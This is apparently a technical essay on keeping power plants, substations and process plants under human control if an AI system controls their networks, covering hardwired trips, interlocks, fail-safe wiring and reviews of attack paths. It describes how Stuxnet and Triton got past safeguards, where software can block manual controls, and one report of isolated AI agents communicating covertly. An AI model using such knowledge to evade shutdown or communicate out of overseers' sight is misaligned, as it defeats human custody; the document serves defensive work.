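# Manual overrides and non-digital interlocks for keeping physical infrastructure out of AI's reach

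## How software and people operate physical equipment

A human-only control is one that works only when a person physically operates it and that software cannot block. The handwheel on a valve or the lever on the front of a circuit breaker can be one. Power plants and electricity grids ran on such controls for decades before they had computers, and many sites still have some. These controls affect what a person at a site could still do if an AI system controlled every networked computer there.

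Human custody, meaning people's practical ability to stop, run or withhold a facility whatever any AI system does, depends on details that people outside the trade rarely see. A red button may cut the current directly, or it may only send a signal to a computer. A breaker that someone has opened by hand may stay open, or a remote command may close it again moments later.

### One command, from the screen to the spring

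A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt a large current. To open one at a substation thirty miles away, an operator might click on its symbol on a control-room screen. The screen is part of a supervisory control system (SCADA), the computers and communication links through which operators watch and command distant equipment. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the usual arrangement in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control equipment. A control server at the control center sends the command by radio, telephone, cable or satellite to the site controller, a small industrial computer at the substation. The server also polls each site for its condition at intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds), so the operator sees the breaker's condition through the same chain that carried the command.

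At the substation, the command may pass through a protective relay, a device that senses a fault and tells a breaker to open. Older relays are electromechanical, and newer ones are computers. According to NIST, most newer relays have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control center. This is useful during a short circuit, when there is no time to wait for instructions, but it also means that an "open" command can begin at the relay without involving an operator or the control center.

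Past the relay's output contact, the path is electrical and then mechanical. The IEEE Power System Relaying Committee's *Relay Trip Circuit Design* (1999) describes a storage battery at the substation, typically supplying 125 or 250 volts. When the relay closes its contact, battery current flows through the breaker's trip coil, an electromagnet that releases a latch. According to *Electrical Distribution Systems*, a 1992 training handbook from the US Department of Energy, a large breaker compresses a set of tripping springs as it closes, and the latch keeps them compressed. When something moves the latch, the springs force the breaker's contacts apart. The springs supply the energy that opens the breaker, so the computers only have to trigger the latch's release.

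The table marks where software could give the command, block it or alter it.

| Point on the path | Give | Block | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room screen | Send "open" with no operator present | Drop the operator's click | Display the wrong breaker or a false position |
| Control server | Issue the command itself | Discard the command | Address it to another breaker, or change "open" to "close" |
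| Communication link | Insert a false message | Lose the message | Change it on the way |
| Site controller | Act on its own program | Fail to pass the command on | Operate a different output |
| Digital protective relay | Trip the breaker on its own settings | Fail to trip | Change the current at which it trips |
| Hardwired trip circuit | Only through a contact that a computer operates | Only through a contact that a computer operates | No |
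| Latch and springs | No | No | No |

A hardwired control is connected by dedicated wires and relays, so its action does not depend on a program or a network message. But a breaker's control circuit usually includes permissive contacts, small switches that keep the breaker from operating when something is wrong. The US Bureau of Reclamation runs 53 hydroelectric plants, and its *Maintenance of Power Circuit Breakers* (2024) tells staff to verify every device that physically affects opening or closing, because testing the control switch alone leaves these contacts unchecked. If a computer's output drives one of them, software can keep the breaker from operating even though its circuit looks hardwired.

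### The same breaker, by hand

A person standing at the breaker can operate it by hand. On the large breaker pictured in *Electrical Distribution Systems*, pulling the tripping lever at the bottom front opens the breaker without a battery, relay or network. To close it, the person pulls a big handle to compress the closing springs, then presses a small lever to release them. The manufacturer ABB still offers manual charging, closing and tripping on an outdoor breaker whose springs are normally charged by a motor.

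Breaker controls vary with size. According to the engineering reference *Circuit Breakers and Disconnects*, most low-voltage breakers have no trip or close coils. They open automatically when the current is too high, and someone has to close them by hand. Their controls are human-only unintentionally, because there was no need to operate them remotely. For some high-voltage types, the Energy Department handbook describes only electrical operation, so someone would have to check the equipment itself for a mechanical trip lever.

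Two controls that look the same from outside can work differently. A button on the breaker's cabinet may push the latch through a rod, energize the trip coil, or send an input to a digital relay, and only the rod makes it a human-only control. Many breakers also have a selector switch marked "local" and "remote". Turning it to "local" shuts the network out if the switch's contacts physically break the remote circuit. If the switch only sends a signal to a computer, the computer's program still determines which commands are accepted.

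Opening a breaker does not ensure that it stays open. According to Electrical Engineering Portal, a trade publication, a fully charged breaker stores enough energy in its springs to open, close and open again. The motor on the ABB outdoor model recharges the closing spring in under 15 seconds. A remote "close" command could therefore reclose a breaker that someone has just opened with the lever. The IEEE Power System Relaying Committee lists it as a standard feature that a breaker must always trip if trip and close signals arrive together, but this keeps the breaker open only while the trip signal lasts.

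Keeping the breaker open requires an additional feature. One ABB manual describes a switch, included where applicable, that prevents electrical reclosing after a manual trip until someone resets it by hand. Schneider Electric describes a motor-driven breaker that a person can reset only on site after it trips on an electrical fault. These features are easy to overlook in a catalogue, but they matter more than the lever for keeping the breaker under human control.

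NIST warns that non-digital controls can require operators to travel to a remote site, and that people may respond more slowly than automatic controls. Software may also control whether operators can reach the breaker, because in a typical electronic access system a badge reader sends their credentials to a door controller, which checks them against a server that may be in the cloud. If nobody has used a manual control for ten years, its presence is fairly weak evidence that it works. The Bureau of Reclamation has found that lubricant dries out in idle breakers, sometimes enough that the first opening is slower than the manufacturer allows. Its remedy is to operate the breaker periodically.

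### Mechanical, electrical and software interlocks

An interlock is a device that prevents an action until a set condition is met. Interlocks are usually meant to protect workers and machines from actions taken in the wrong order, but they also determine what an intruder in the control system can make a machine do.

A mechanical interlock works through the shape and movement of solid parts, so no message can defeat it. In many office filing cabinets, pulling out one drawer slides a bar that holds the others shut, which keeps the cabinet from tipping over. An electrical interlock uses a switch or relay in the circuit. Opening the door of a microwave oven moves switches that cut power to the part that makes the microwaves. Someone with tools can bypass these switches, but a program cannot, provided the switches interrupt the power directly. A software interlock is a condition in a program.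 For example, a washing machine may keep its door locked until a sensor detects that the water has drained. Anyone who can rewrite the program or falsify the sensor's reading can defeat the interlock.

People also defeat interlocks. In many of the accident reports that mention interlocks, an operator deliberately bypassed one to get on with a job. An interlock can also block someone who needs to stop or start the machine, as a permissive contact on a breaker can. To keep equipment under human control, it is therefore useful to know who can satisfy each interlock's condition and who can fake it.

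Trapped-key interlocking is a mechanical method of linking two or more devices by making them share a key. For example, it can link the power switch and the door of a high-voltage enclosure. The French inventor Paul Bouré devised such locks for railways in 1893, and electrical utilities and chemical plants use them widely today.

1. While the power is on, the key sits in a lock on the switch and will not come out.
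2. A worker turns the power off and then turns the key. This slides a bolt into place that stops anyone from switching the power back on, and it frees the key.
3. The worker carries the key to the door and unlocks it. The door lock now traps the key for as long as the door is open.
4. Where people go right inside, the worker takes a second key out of the door lock and keeps it. Nobody can lock the door until that key comes back.
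5. To restore power, the worker returns the second key, locks the door, takes the first key back to the switch and turns it, which withdraws the bolt.

Nothing in this sequence needs a computer or even electricity. Power can be restored only when the key is physically present, and a person can carry the key away. That makes the method attractive for purposes well beyond worker safety, but it has limitations. A duplicate key defeats it. Some versions add an electromagnet that holds the key until a circuit is dead, and if a computer controls that circuit, the sequence depends on software again. What the bolt blocks is also worth checking, because a bolt that stops only the outside handle may leave a motor free to move the contacts.

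### Fail-safe design

A device is fail-safe if its own failure doesn't increase the danger. The most common way to build one is to make the machine depend on a continuous supply of something to keep going. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so if a hose splits, the brakes come on. An emergency-stop button on a factory machine is normally a closed switch that carries current while the machine runs. Pressing the button, cutting the wire or losing power interrupts the current and stops the machine.

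This arrangement can protect against hostile software because stopping the machine requires no message that the software could block. The protection holds only if the button's circuit carries the power that keeps the machine on. In a well-built installation, pressing the button directly cuts power to the machine's main switch and signals the controller at the same moment. If the button is wired only to the controller, whether the machine stops depends on the controller's program.

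Ordinary circuit breakers work the other way round. The IEEE Power System Relaying Committee describes a latch that holds the breaker closed until current reaches the trip coil, so if the wire to the coil is cut, the breaker stays closed and the coil can't trip it. This design is reasonable for a grid, where a dead battery in one substation should not black out a town. On important lines, utilities reduce the risk of a failed trip with a second trip coil and sometimes a second battery. Buyers who want a breaker that opens when it loses control power can choose one with an undervoltage device. The device in the ABB manual must have power before the breaker will close, and it trips the breaker if that power is lost.

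Cutting power to a generator's controls does not always stop the generator, and it can lead to damage. In May 2011, a short circuit occurred in the control wiring of a generator at a Bureau of Reclamation hydroelectric plant. The small breaker that should have cleared it failed to trip; there was no sign that anyone had maintained it in 60 years. The main breaker upstream eventually tripped instead, cutting control, protection and alarm power to all four generators. Three were running at the time, and two of them kept running throughout the event without those systems. That September, another short circuit disabled most of a Reclamation generator's control and protection circuits, and the generator suffered extensive damage.

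What counts as safe also depends on what people are protecting. An electronic lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape a fire, but it also lets intruders in. One that stays locked keeps intruders out but can trap people inside. A designer has to decide which failure would be worse for each door, breaker and valve.

### Stopping, running and withholding

The phrase "manual control" runs together three abilities that need different equipment and often different people.

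Stopping a facility means bringing it to a halt without wrecking it. This tends to be the easiest function to keep under human control, because springs, gravity and pressure can stop the equipment once somebody releases them. Many plants also have a safety system, separate from the normal controls, that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses its limits. Safety systems traditionally had an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside world. NIST notes that some newer designs combine safety and control, and that a sophisticated attacker who gets into one may then reach the other. A safety system that runs on a computer is valuable, but it is not a human-only control.

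To run a facility without its computers, operators need gauges and alarms that work without the digital system, so they can tell what the process is doing. They also need valves and switches they can move by hand, and analog devices such as governors and pressure regulators to control anything that changes too fast for a person to follow. NIST's guide lists all of these among the non-digital controls that can limit the damage from an attack, but it also notes that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of some processes. Staffing can be a limit too, since a plant that still has all its original handwheels may not have enough people to operate them through a night shift.

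Withholding means keeping a facility, or its output, from someone who wants it. This could be an AI system sending commands over a network, or people acting on its behalf in person. The useful tools are locks, keys, manual resets and missing parts, along with people who will refuse to hand over the keys or parts. Weapons designers have taken this furthest, with measures such as the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to act together.

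A facility can have one of these abilities without the others. A factory with a good emergency-stop button but only digital displays can stop but cannot run by hand, and if its start command travels over the network, a remote command could restart it. A rural substation with working levers and a flimsy fence may let a crew switch circuits by hand for weeks, but the crew cannot keep determined intruders away from the levers. If a disconnect switch is padlocked open and the only key is in a safe, withholding is secure, but nobody can use the equipment behind the switch.

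These abilities also conflict. Fail-safe wiring makes a plant easy to stop, including for an attacker who wants a blackout. If an AI system needed a plant's electricity, people would want to shut the plant down and keep it off. If the system were instead trying to cut the power to a city, the emergency-stop button would be no use, and keeping the power on would depend on whether the crew could run the plant by hand.

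## Finding every digital path to a dangerous or vital function

A large plant has thousands of valves, motors and breakers, and its owner can't keep a hand-operated control on every one. Someone has to decide which functions matter most and then find out how software can reach them. The work goes in this order:

1. List the functions whose misuse or loss would do the most harm.
2. Trace each function from the command to the physical motion, through every computer, wire and person on the way.
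3. At each point, ask whether software can start the action, prevent it, change its limits or falsify what people see.
4. Choose a barrier for each path that could lead to serious harm.

Misuse and loss can involve the same equipment. A dam operator has to worry about software opening the gates above a town and about software keeping them shut during a flood.

### Starting from a network that is already lost

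The procedure above assumes that intruders have already got in and limits what they can then do to the equipment, whereas most computer security aims to keep them out. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, was an early advocate of this approach. His *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) advised the US government to give up some of the benefits of computing in exchange for better security in the systems that matter most. The news site ExecutiveGov quotes the rule that critical systems should have cyber capabilities "no more extensive than required to perform their core mission". If nobody needs to open a valve remotely, the cheapest protection is to remove its motor. In a talk of the same title, Danzig (2015) also recommended backing up critical systems with separate subsystems that rely on analog equipment and people.

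Later in 2015, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andrew Bochman applied similar reasoning to electricity in *The National Security Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure*. They wanted to isolate critical equipment from the grid's increasingly complex control networks. According to Fairley, in *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*, Assante had earlier led the Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory, the first demonstration that remote signals could destroy an industrial machine. Fairley also reports that the research Assante started there inspired a US bill on analog grid controls. In a written comment to the National Academies, a colleague said Assante considered cyber hygiene (routine precautions such as software updates and good passwords), even when done well, "barely a speed bump" for some well-resourced attackers.

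The laboratory turned the principle into a procedure called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) starts from the assumption that the attacker already has access, including every password and firewall permission, understands the equipment, and has the tools and engineering expertise to misuse it. This assumption is useful for anyone worried about capable AI, because it avoids an argument over whether a particular AI system could break into a particular network.

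The Idaho assumptions go further than the AI case requires in one respect, because they also give the attacker physical access. An attacker at the site can move a lever that only works by hand, so human-only controls are most useful against an AI system that has neither robots nor human helpers there.

### Deciding which functions matter

Freeman and colleagues rank events by their consequences rather than how likely an attack is. A team first agrees on a threshold, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. It then lists events that would cross the threshold, drawing on past accidents, natural disasters and known attacks, and drops any that nobody could cause through computers.

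Some of the best candidates lie outside the site or look unimportant on their own. A gas pipeline may supply several power stations. A single smart meter matters to one household, but if a utility has installed the same model everywhere, one flaw could let an attacker disconnect customers across its whole territory.

The team rates each event on six criteria, usually as 0, 1, 3 or 5, and multiplies each rating by a weight. Freeman and colleagues demonstrate this with an accident at a new power plant. A power interruption disabled the control system, neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started, and a steam turbine slowed to a stop without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million and the owner lost another $30 million in income.

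| Criterion | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Breadth of the attack | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The total is 38 points out of a possible 70, or 54%. Scoring events this way means a team has to explain its ranking, but it can produce odd results. With these weights, an attack that killed several people at one site and had no other serious effect would score 10 out of 70, or 14%. Increasing the safety weight to 3, as the Idaho method allows, raises the score only to 20%. It seems safer to put any event that could kill people on the list, whatever its score.

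The scores also omit functions that the owner has no commercial reason to count. Losing its last manual shutoff causes a data center no outage or repair bill. The loss matters only when someone needs to shut the data center down while whatever controls its computers is trying to keep it running. Anyone concerned with human custody should therefore manually add to the list the means of stopping the facility, running it and withholding its use.

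### Tracing backwards from the moving part

Freeman and colleagues advise starting with the equipment that would have to move or fail, and working backwards. The direction matters because an attacker may have countless ways into a company's network, but only a few things can physically move a given valve. If compressed air moves it, the path leads back to the small electric valve that admits the air, the wire to that valve, and the controller the wire connects to. A handwheel, if there is one, is a separate path. The list can be complete near the equipment, but further out it branches into operator stations, engineers' laptops, suppliers and remote-access accounts, and nobody can be sure of having found everything.

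Freeman and colleagues compare the possible attacks to the branches of a tree, which meet at the trunk, and call the places where attacks meet choke points. They acknowledge that a team's list of attack routes won't be exhaustive, and they tell teams to concentrate on the most plausible ones. An incomplete list would be a serious weakness if the defense had to block each route separately. A barrier at the choke point works even against a route that nobody thought of, provided every way of moving the valve passes through that point.

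Some paths exist only occasionally, such as when a technician connects a laptop once a year or a contractor installs an update. In the Havex campaign of 2014, attackers altered update packages for industrial equipment, so victims doing their own maintenance could infect machines that had no internet connection. The trace therefore has to cover servicing, repair and replacement as well as normal operation. Someone should also check the physical wiring, because drawings go out of date.

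The finished map would be very useful to an attacker. Freeman and colleagues want teams to share it only with people who need it and to work on it only on authorized computers. They warn that facts that are harmless alone can be revealing in combination. For example, a job advertisement asking for experience with one manufacturer's controllers suggests which controllers the company uses. If the feared attacker is an AI system with free access to the company's network, the map is probably best kept on paper in a locked cabinet.

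### Asking whether each safeguard can be hacked

Chemical plants and refineries already have much of the list they need in their process hazard analyses. In these studies, a team goes through the plant section by section, considers deviations such as high pressure, low temperature or reverse flow, and records the possible causes, consequences and safeguards for each. According to *Integrate Cybersecurity into Process Hazard Analyses*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the studies generally consider unintentional causes such as human error or equipment failure. But two safeguards that would rarely fail on the same day by accident may both depend on one computer, and an intruder who controls it could disable both.

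Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a review that reuses the existing study. For each scenario, the analyst asks whether someone who had taken over the control system could cause it. If so, the analyst asks whether that person could also disable each safeguard. Marszal generally counts control loops, digital safety functions and operators' responses to alarms as hackable, and mechanical devices such as relief valves as unhackable. If any safeguard is unhackable, the analyst goes on to the next scenario.

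Marszal's example is a reactor where a chemical feed reacts with hydrogen over several beds of catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so the plant injects cool hydrogen between the beds. If that flow stops, the next bed gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. Eventually the vessel and its piping can melt open. The original study listed three safeguards: two alarms that call for an operator response and a digital safety function that closes a valve.

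The four questions about software give discouraging answers here:

- **Start:** The control system can close the valve that supplies the cool hydrogen.
- **Prevent:** An attacker who controls the safety system can freeze its output, so that it never responds to the rising temperature.
- **Change limits:** Anyone able to reprogram the safety controller could raise the temperature at which it acts.
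- **Falsify:** An attacker can disable the alarms and hold the flow reading on the operator's screen at its last normal value.

When every safeguard is hackable, Marszal's method assigns the control system a security level from 1 to 4, based on how bad the accident would be. A fire that might kill one person requires level 2, which the plant in the example can reach with familiar measures. If the same accident released a toxic cloud that could kill several people off-site, it would require level 4, which most plants could reach only through very difficult and expensive changes. Level 4 is meant to protect against attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation. A capable AI system trying to take over would presumably fit that description regardless of the size of the accident, so a level 2 rating gives little assurance against one.

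The review treats a person's work on purely mechanical equipment as unhackable. The equipment can't be hacked, but false readings could still mislead the person into turning the wrong valve.

### How an attack changes the odds

Marszal's test is pass-or-fail, and one unhackable safeguard is enough to pass, so it doesn't measure how much protection remains once the digital safeguards are gone. Engineers estimate the remaining protection with a layers-of-protection calculation, multiplying the frequency of a hazard by the chance that each safeguard fails. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

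| | In normal operation | During an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard arises | 0.1 times a year | Certain |
| Alarm and operator fail | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| Digital safety system fails | 1 in 100 | Certain |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Result | 1 accident in a million years | 1 accident in 100 attacks |

In normal operation, the calculated accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000001 a year. This calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. An attacker who starts the hazard and disables both digital layers removes that independence and leaves only the relief valve. Without the valve, every such attack would cause an accident.

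Suppose the owner replaced the valve with a second digital safety system that also fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate in normal operation would still be one in a million years, so the change could pass an ordinary safety study. But an attacker who could disable all the digital layers would now succeed every time. According to *Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on cyber-informed engineering, standard probabilistic assessments start from equipment failure or human error, so they would not reveal the difference.

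One in 100 may also be too high a risk. If an attack got this far once every ten years, the plant could expect an accident every thousand years, which is a thousand times the rate in normal operation. If an AI system attacked 100 identical plants at once, the chance of at least one accident would be about 63%. A second mechanical safeguard as reliable as the valve would reduce the risk at each plant to 1 in 10,000, provided that a single fault, such as a blocked pipe, could not disable both. All these figures assume that the plants maintain their valves, and an attacker who found out which plants had neglected theirs could target those.

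### Choosing a barrier

Idaho's procedure distinguishes protections, which make the harmful event impossible to cause through computers, from mitigations, which help people detect an attack, contain it or recover. In Freeman and colleagues' example of a protection, a computer controls the pump that fills a storage tank, and a separate float switch physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid gets too high. An attacker who takes over the computer still cannot overfill the tank.

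Some hazards have no such simple remedy. In the reactor example, Marszal found that no self-contained mechanical device would stop the runaway reaction, and a vessel with a higher temperature rating wouldn't help because the temperature had no upper limit. The solution was an analog copy of the digital safety function. A second temperature sensor produces a current that varies with temperature. If the current passes the limit, a relay cuts power to a small valve, which vents the air from the main valve and lets it close. The digital safety function can also close the main valve, but it can't stop the analog one from doing so.

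Roxey built a comparable device for rotating machines such as the pumps that supply a city's drinking water. Fairley describes a box the size of two stacked decks of cards that monitors the grid's alternating current and blocks any switching command that would put the pump out of step with it. It has no network connection, and nobody can reprogram it. According to the comment to the National Academies, Roxey later proposed a rule that highly critical systems must have protection "that can be shown effective via Deterministic Methods". This means, roughly, that an engineer should be able to show from the design that the protection will work, without estimating how likely an attacker is to get past it.

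The usual barriers stop different things, and each has its own ways of failing.

| Barrier | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve, which opens when pressure overcomes a spring | Excess pressure, whatever the cause | It sticks or clogs, someone shuts the pipe leading to it, or it is too small for the event |
| Fuse, a metal link that melts under excess current | Excess current, until someone replaces the fuse | Someone fits the wrong size or bridges it; damage can occur below its limit |
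| Mechanical trip, such as a spring-held weight that flies outward and releases a latch | Excess speed in a turbine | It seizes from disuse or has the wrong setting |
| Hardwired relay with its own sensor | Operation beyond a fixed limit | The contacts weld together, the sensor dies, or the sensor turns out to be programmable |
| Key switch | Reprogramming or remote commands, while the key is in the locked position | Someone leaves the key in the wrong position, or software decides whether to obey the switch |
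| One-way data link, which has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other | Commands coming in over that link | Another connection bypasses it; the outgoing data may still be false |
| Air gap | Network traffic from outside | Portable drives, laptops, updates and new parts carry software across |

A relief valve, fuse, mechanical trip or hardwired relay responds to a physical condition, so it responds the same way however the attacker got in. A key switch, one-way link or air gap only keeps messages out, and an attacker who gets past it has full use of the equipment behind it. Where a mechanical or hardwired barrier is feasible, it is usually the better last line of defense, and an air gap or one-way link is worth having in front of it.

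Product names don't reliably show which kind of barrier a site has. Marszal's list of safeguards that resist hacking includes motor monitoring devices and relays that monitor the current in an instrument's circuit. Both now come in digital versions with settings that a technician can change from a laptop, and the trace counts such a relay as a computer.

Barriers that shut a process down can't keep a vital function going, and an attacker who wants an outage might push the process to its limit to trigger the shutdown. To guard against losing the function, people need a second way to perform it, such as a local start switch wired to bypass the controller or a valve with a handwheel.

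Cost is another obstacle. The Langner Group, a security firm, cites Danzig's observation that users commonly buy less security than they could get because it is expensive and inconvenient. An extra float switch is cheap, but an analog copy of a safety function needs its own sensor, wiring and maintenance, and every new device can fail and stop the plant when nothing is wrong. The Idaho procedure calls for a cost-benefit review before a site installs any of these devices. The expense and the risk of false shutdowns are a good reason to keep the list of functions short.

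### When the barrier only keeps messages out

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network had an air gap, but the worm could travel on portable drives. Once inside, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The displays failed as a safeguard because they got their information through the system that the worm had corrupted.

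Buntz (2018), in *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, asked whether hardwired vibration sensors with no software could have at least partly thwarted the attack. Such sensors might have given the operators an independent warning, but only if the signal went straight to a gauge or a trip. If the signal had passed through the same controllers, the worm could have replaced that reading too.

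Isolation has also failed to keep AI systems apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

The 2017 Triton attack reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had a physical key switch, and turning the key to "run" should have made it refuse new programs. Staff had left the key in the "program" position, so the attackers could load their own code over the network.

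The controllers' self-checks still detected a fault while the attackers were at work, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. The investigation of that shutdown uncovered the intrusion. This was lucky, because a more careful attacker might not have caused the fault.

Turning the key back would not have fully solved the problem, because the attackers had designed their code to keep working in either position. Whoever controlled the software could ignore the key, just as they could ignore a breaker's "local" and "remote" switch that only signals a computer. A stronger design would have the key physically break the circuit used for programming. Someone would still have to turn it back after each maintenance visit, and a lamp wired directly to the switch would let anyone walking past see if they had forgotten.

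## Protecting and shutting down a power plant without software

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear reactor, an operator can stop the chain reaction by turning one switch; springs and gravity then complete the shutdown. But the fuel goes on producing heat, and somebody has to keep cooling it. A gas-fired plant is easier to stop, since closing the gas supply puts out its flames. Both kinds of plant have large turbines that can destroy themselves faster than a person can react.

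### From the control rods back to the switch

Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described how one reactor drops its rods in *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of two incidents at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Traced backwards from the rods, the chain is:

1. Electromagnets hold the rods above the core and need a continuous current to do so.
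2. The current flows through two trip breakers, one after the other. If either opens, the rods fall into the core.
3. Each breaker has two devices that can open it. An undervoltage device acts when it loses power, and a shunt coil acts when it receives power, like the trip coil on a substation breaker.
4. Automatic logic compares readings such as water level with fixed limits. When a reading crosses its limit, the logic cuts power to the undervoltage devices.
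5. A manual switch in the control room, wired to the breakers, operates both devices without going through the logic.

Most of this chain is fail-safe, since a cut wire or a failed power supply drops the rods. Once a breaker is open, software can't hold the rods up. In boiling-water reactors, the other common type, water pressure pushes the rods up from below, so an assessor has to trace valves and pressurized tanks instead.

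### Salem, February 1983

On February 22, 1983, operators were starting up Salem's Unit 1 and had reached 20% power when part of the plant lost electricity. The water level in the steam generators, where the reactor's heat boils water for the turbine, fell quickly. The automatic logic sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. About 3 seconds later, an operator who had seen the falling level tripped the reactor by hand, and the rods dropped.

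The same thing happened on February 25 at 12% power. This time the manual trip came 25 seconds after the automatic one failed, according to the NRC, or about 30 seconds after, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*.

Nobody had noticed the first failure, partly because the manual trip had worked. The staff looked into why an operator had tripped the reactor, missed that the automatic trip had already failed, and restarted the plant. They discovered the failure only on February 26, when questions from an NRC team led them to re-examine a computer printout.

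The latches in the undervoltage devices had jammed. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance. *Fission Stories #106*, from the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that the breakers had failed as recently as January 9. Workers had then applied an unapproved lubricant, which may have made the breakers stick.

The manual switch worked because it also energized the shunt coils, which the automatic logic did not use. If it had only cut power to the undervoltage devices, it would have depended on the same jammed latches. The undervoltage device was the fail-safe one of the two, but its fail-safe wiring protected against a lost signal or a dead battery, not against the friction that jammed the latches.

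The second breaker gave less protection than it might seem. In NRC's risk model, each breaker had a 0.0015 chance of failing, but if one failed, the other had a 19% chance of failing too. Both would therefore fail about once in 3,500 attempts, compared with about twice in a million if their failures were independent. The model also included a 1 in 10 chance that operators would not trip the reactor by hand. With both breakers known to have failed, the estimated chance of core damage was about 1 in 430 for each event.

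The NRC then required reactors made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox to energize the shunt coil automatically as well. It also required plants to test each trip device separately, because otherwise a breaker could pass its test even if one device had failed.

This made the automatic trip more reliable, but the logic and the manual switch now use the same two devices. If the main mechanism of both breakers jammed, neither the logic nor the switch could open them. Operators would have to cut the magnets' power supply further upstream, or inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the cooling water.

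### What the US regulator requires

Salem's protection system used relays. When designers proposed computers for this job, the NRC worried that one software defect could disable several supposedly separate channels at once. In 1993 its staff proposed also giving operators displays and controls in the main control room that were independent of the safety computers. They wanted this equipment to be hardwired and "safety grade", meaning that it met the strictest quality standards.

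The commissioners accepted the independent controls but weakened the requirements for them. NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* records that they removed the safety-grade requirement and changed "shall be hardwired" to general guidance, to be applied case by case.

The Commission revised the policy in May 2023. Veil (2023) told NRC staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* that applicants can now use risk estimates to justify how much backup they provide. The policy keeps the independent manual controls, which still don't have to be hardwired, but an applicant may propose "a different approach" if the plant's design is comparably safe.

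The latest detailed version is the staff's review guide, NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). For a typical US reactor, it covers five functions:

- controlling the chain reaction
- removing heat from the core
- keeping enough water in the reactor
- closing the pipes that lead out of the containment building
- keeping that building intact

The guide calls for evidence that operators can perform the manual actions reliably, with approved procedures and training. It also recommends connecting the controls downstream of any equipment that the same defect could affect. This also helps against hostile software, because a switch connected there works regardless of what the computer does.

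However, the policy addresses accidental defects, so a second computer running different software could satisfy it, even though an AI system that took over both computers could disable them. Even without an attacker, a software-based backup can stop working without anyone noticing. At the Maine Yankee plant in March 1993, a technician rebooted a control processor to clear some alarms and unknowingly disabled the backup shutdown system, which stayed disabled for about three days.

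The test for human custody should therefore be stricter than the NRC's. Manual controls, including those outside the control room, should work even if every computer at the plant is switched off or under hostile control. An NRC design criterion requires equipment outside the control room that can promptly shut the reactor down and keep it safe while it is still hot, but equipment that meets this criterion may still rely on software.

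Regulators may soon give nuclear plants more freedom. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) describes a November draft that would clarify that plants can sometimes install digital reactor protection systems without prior NRC approval. The comment period was still open in early December. Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports a broader proposal to give both existing and new reactors more flexibility. A license doesn't show that a plant's manual controls are hardwired, so an assessor should check the wiring at each plant.

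### The bolt that stops a turbine

Steam or hot gas turns a turbine while the generator resists. If the generator's breaker opens, the resistance disappears and the turbine speeds up. A large machine might store about as much energy in its rotation as it produces in 5 seconds at full power. That energy rises with the square of the speed, so reaching 110% of normal speed takes 21% more energy, or about 1 second of full-power output. If the turbine goes much faster, its blades can break off or its rotor can burst.

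Nobody could reliably react in a second, so a control that only a human can operate would be too slow. The protection has to be automatic, but it can work without software.

The traditional overspeed trip on a steam turbine is a bolt mounted crosswise in the shaft, slightly off balance and held in by a spring. The outward force on the bolt rises with the square of the speed. At around 110% of rated speed, it overcomes the spring, and the bolt moves out and strikes a lever. The lever releases a latch, which drains the oil pressure that holds the steam valves open, and springs slam the valves shut. Many machines also have a hand lever beside the turbine that releases the same latch.

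Newer turbines generally have electronic overspeed protection, and some owners of older ones have replaced the bolt with it. In a common design, three sensors measure the shaft's speed by counting the teeth of a turning wheel. If two of the three readings are too high, the electronics cut power to small valves, which then drain the oil.

Plants have good reasons to replace the mechanical overspeed bolt with an electronic trip, since a bolt can stick and testing it fully means running the turbine too fast. Technicians can test the electronic trip by sending each channel a false speed signal while the turbine runs normally. But if the speed limit is a software setting, someone who can alter it can disable the protection. Keeping the bolt alongside the electronics would leave one trip that nobody can reprogram, though the owner would have to maintain it and accept some false trips.

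### What works with no command

A spring-loaded relief valve needs no electricity, operator or signal to open. The two valves that relieved the pressure during the first Salem event were power-operated relief valves, which open on a signal. Pressurized-water reactors normally also have spring-loaded valves, set to open at a higher pressure.

Relief valves prevent the reactor's pipes from bursting, but they do it by letting coolant out. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a power-operated relief valve stuck open. Operators took more than two hours to close off the leak, partly because a lamp in the control room showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position. An assessor should look for the same weakness in any indicator that people would rely on during an attack.

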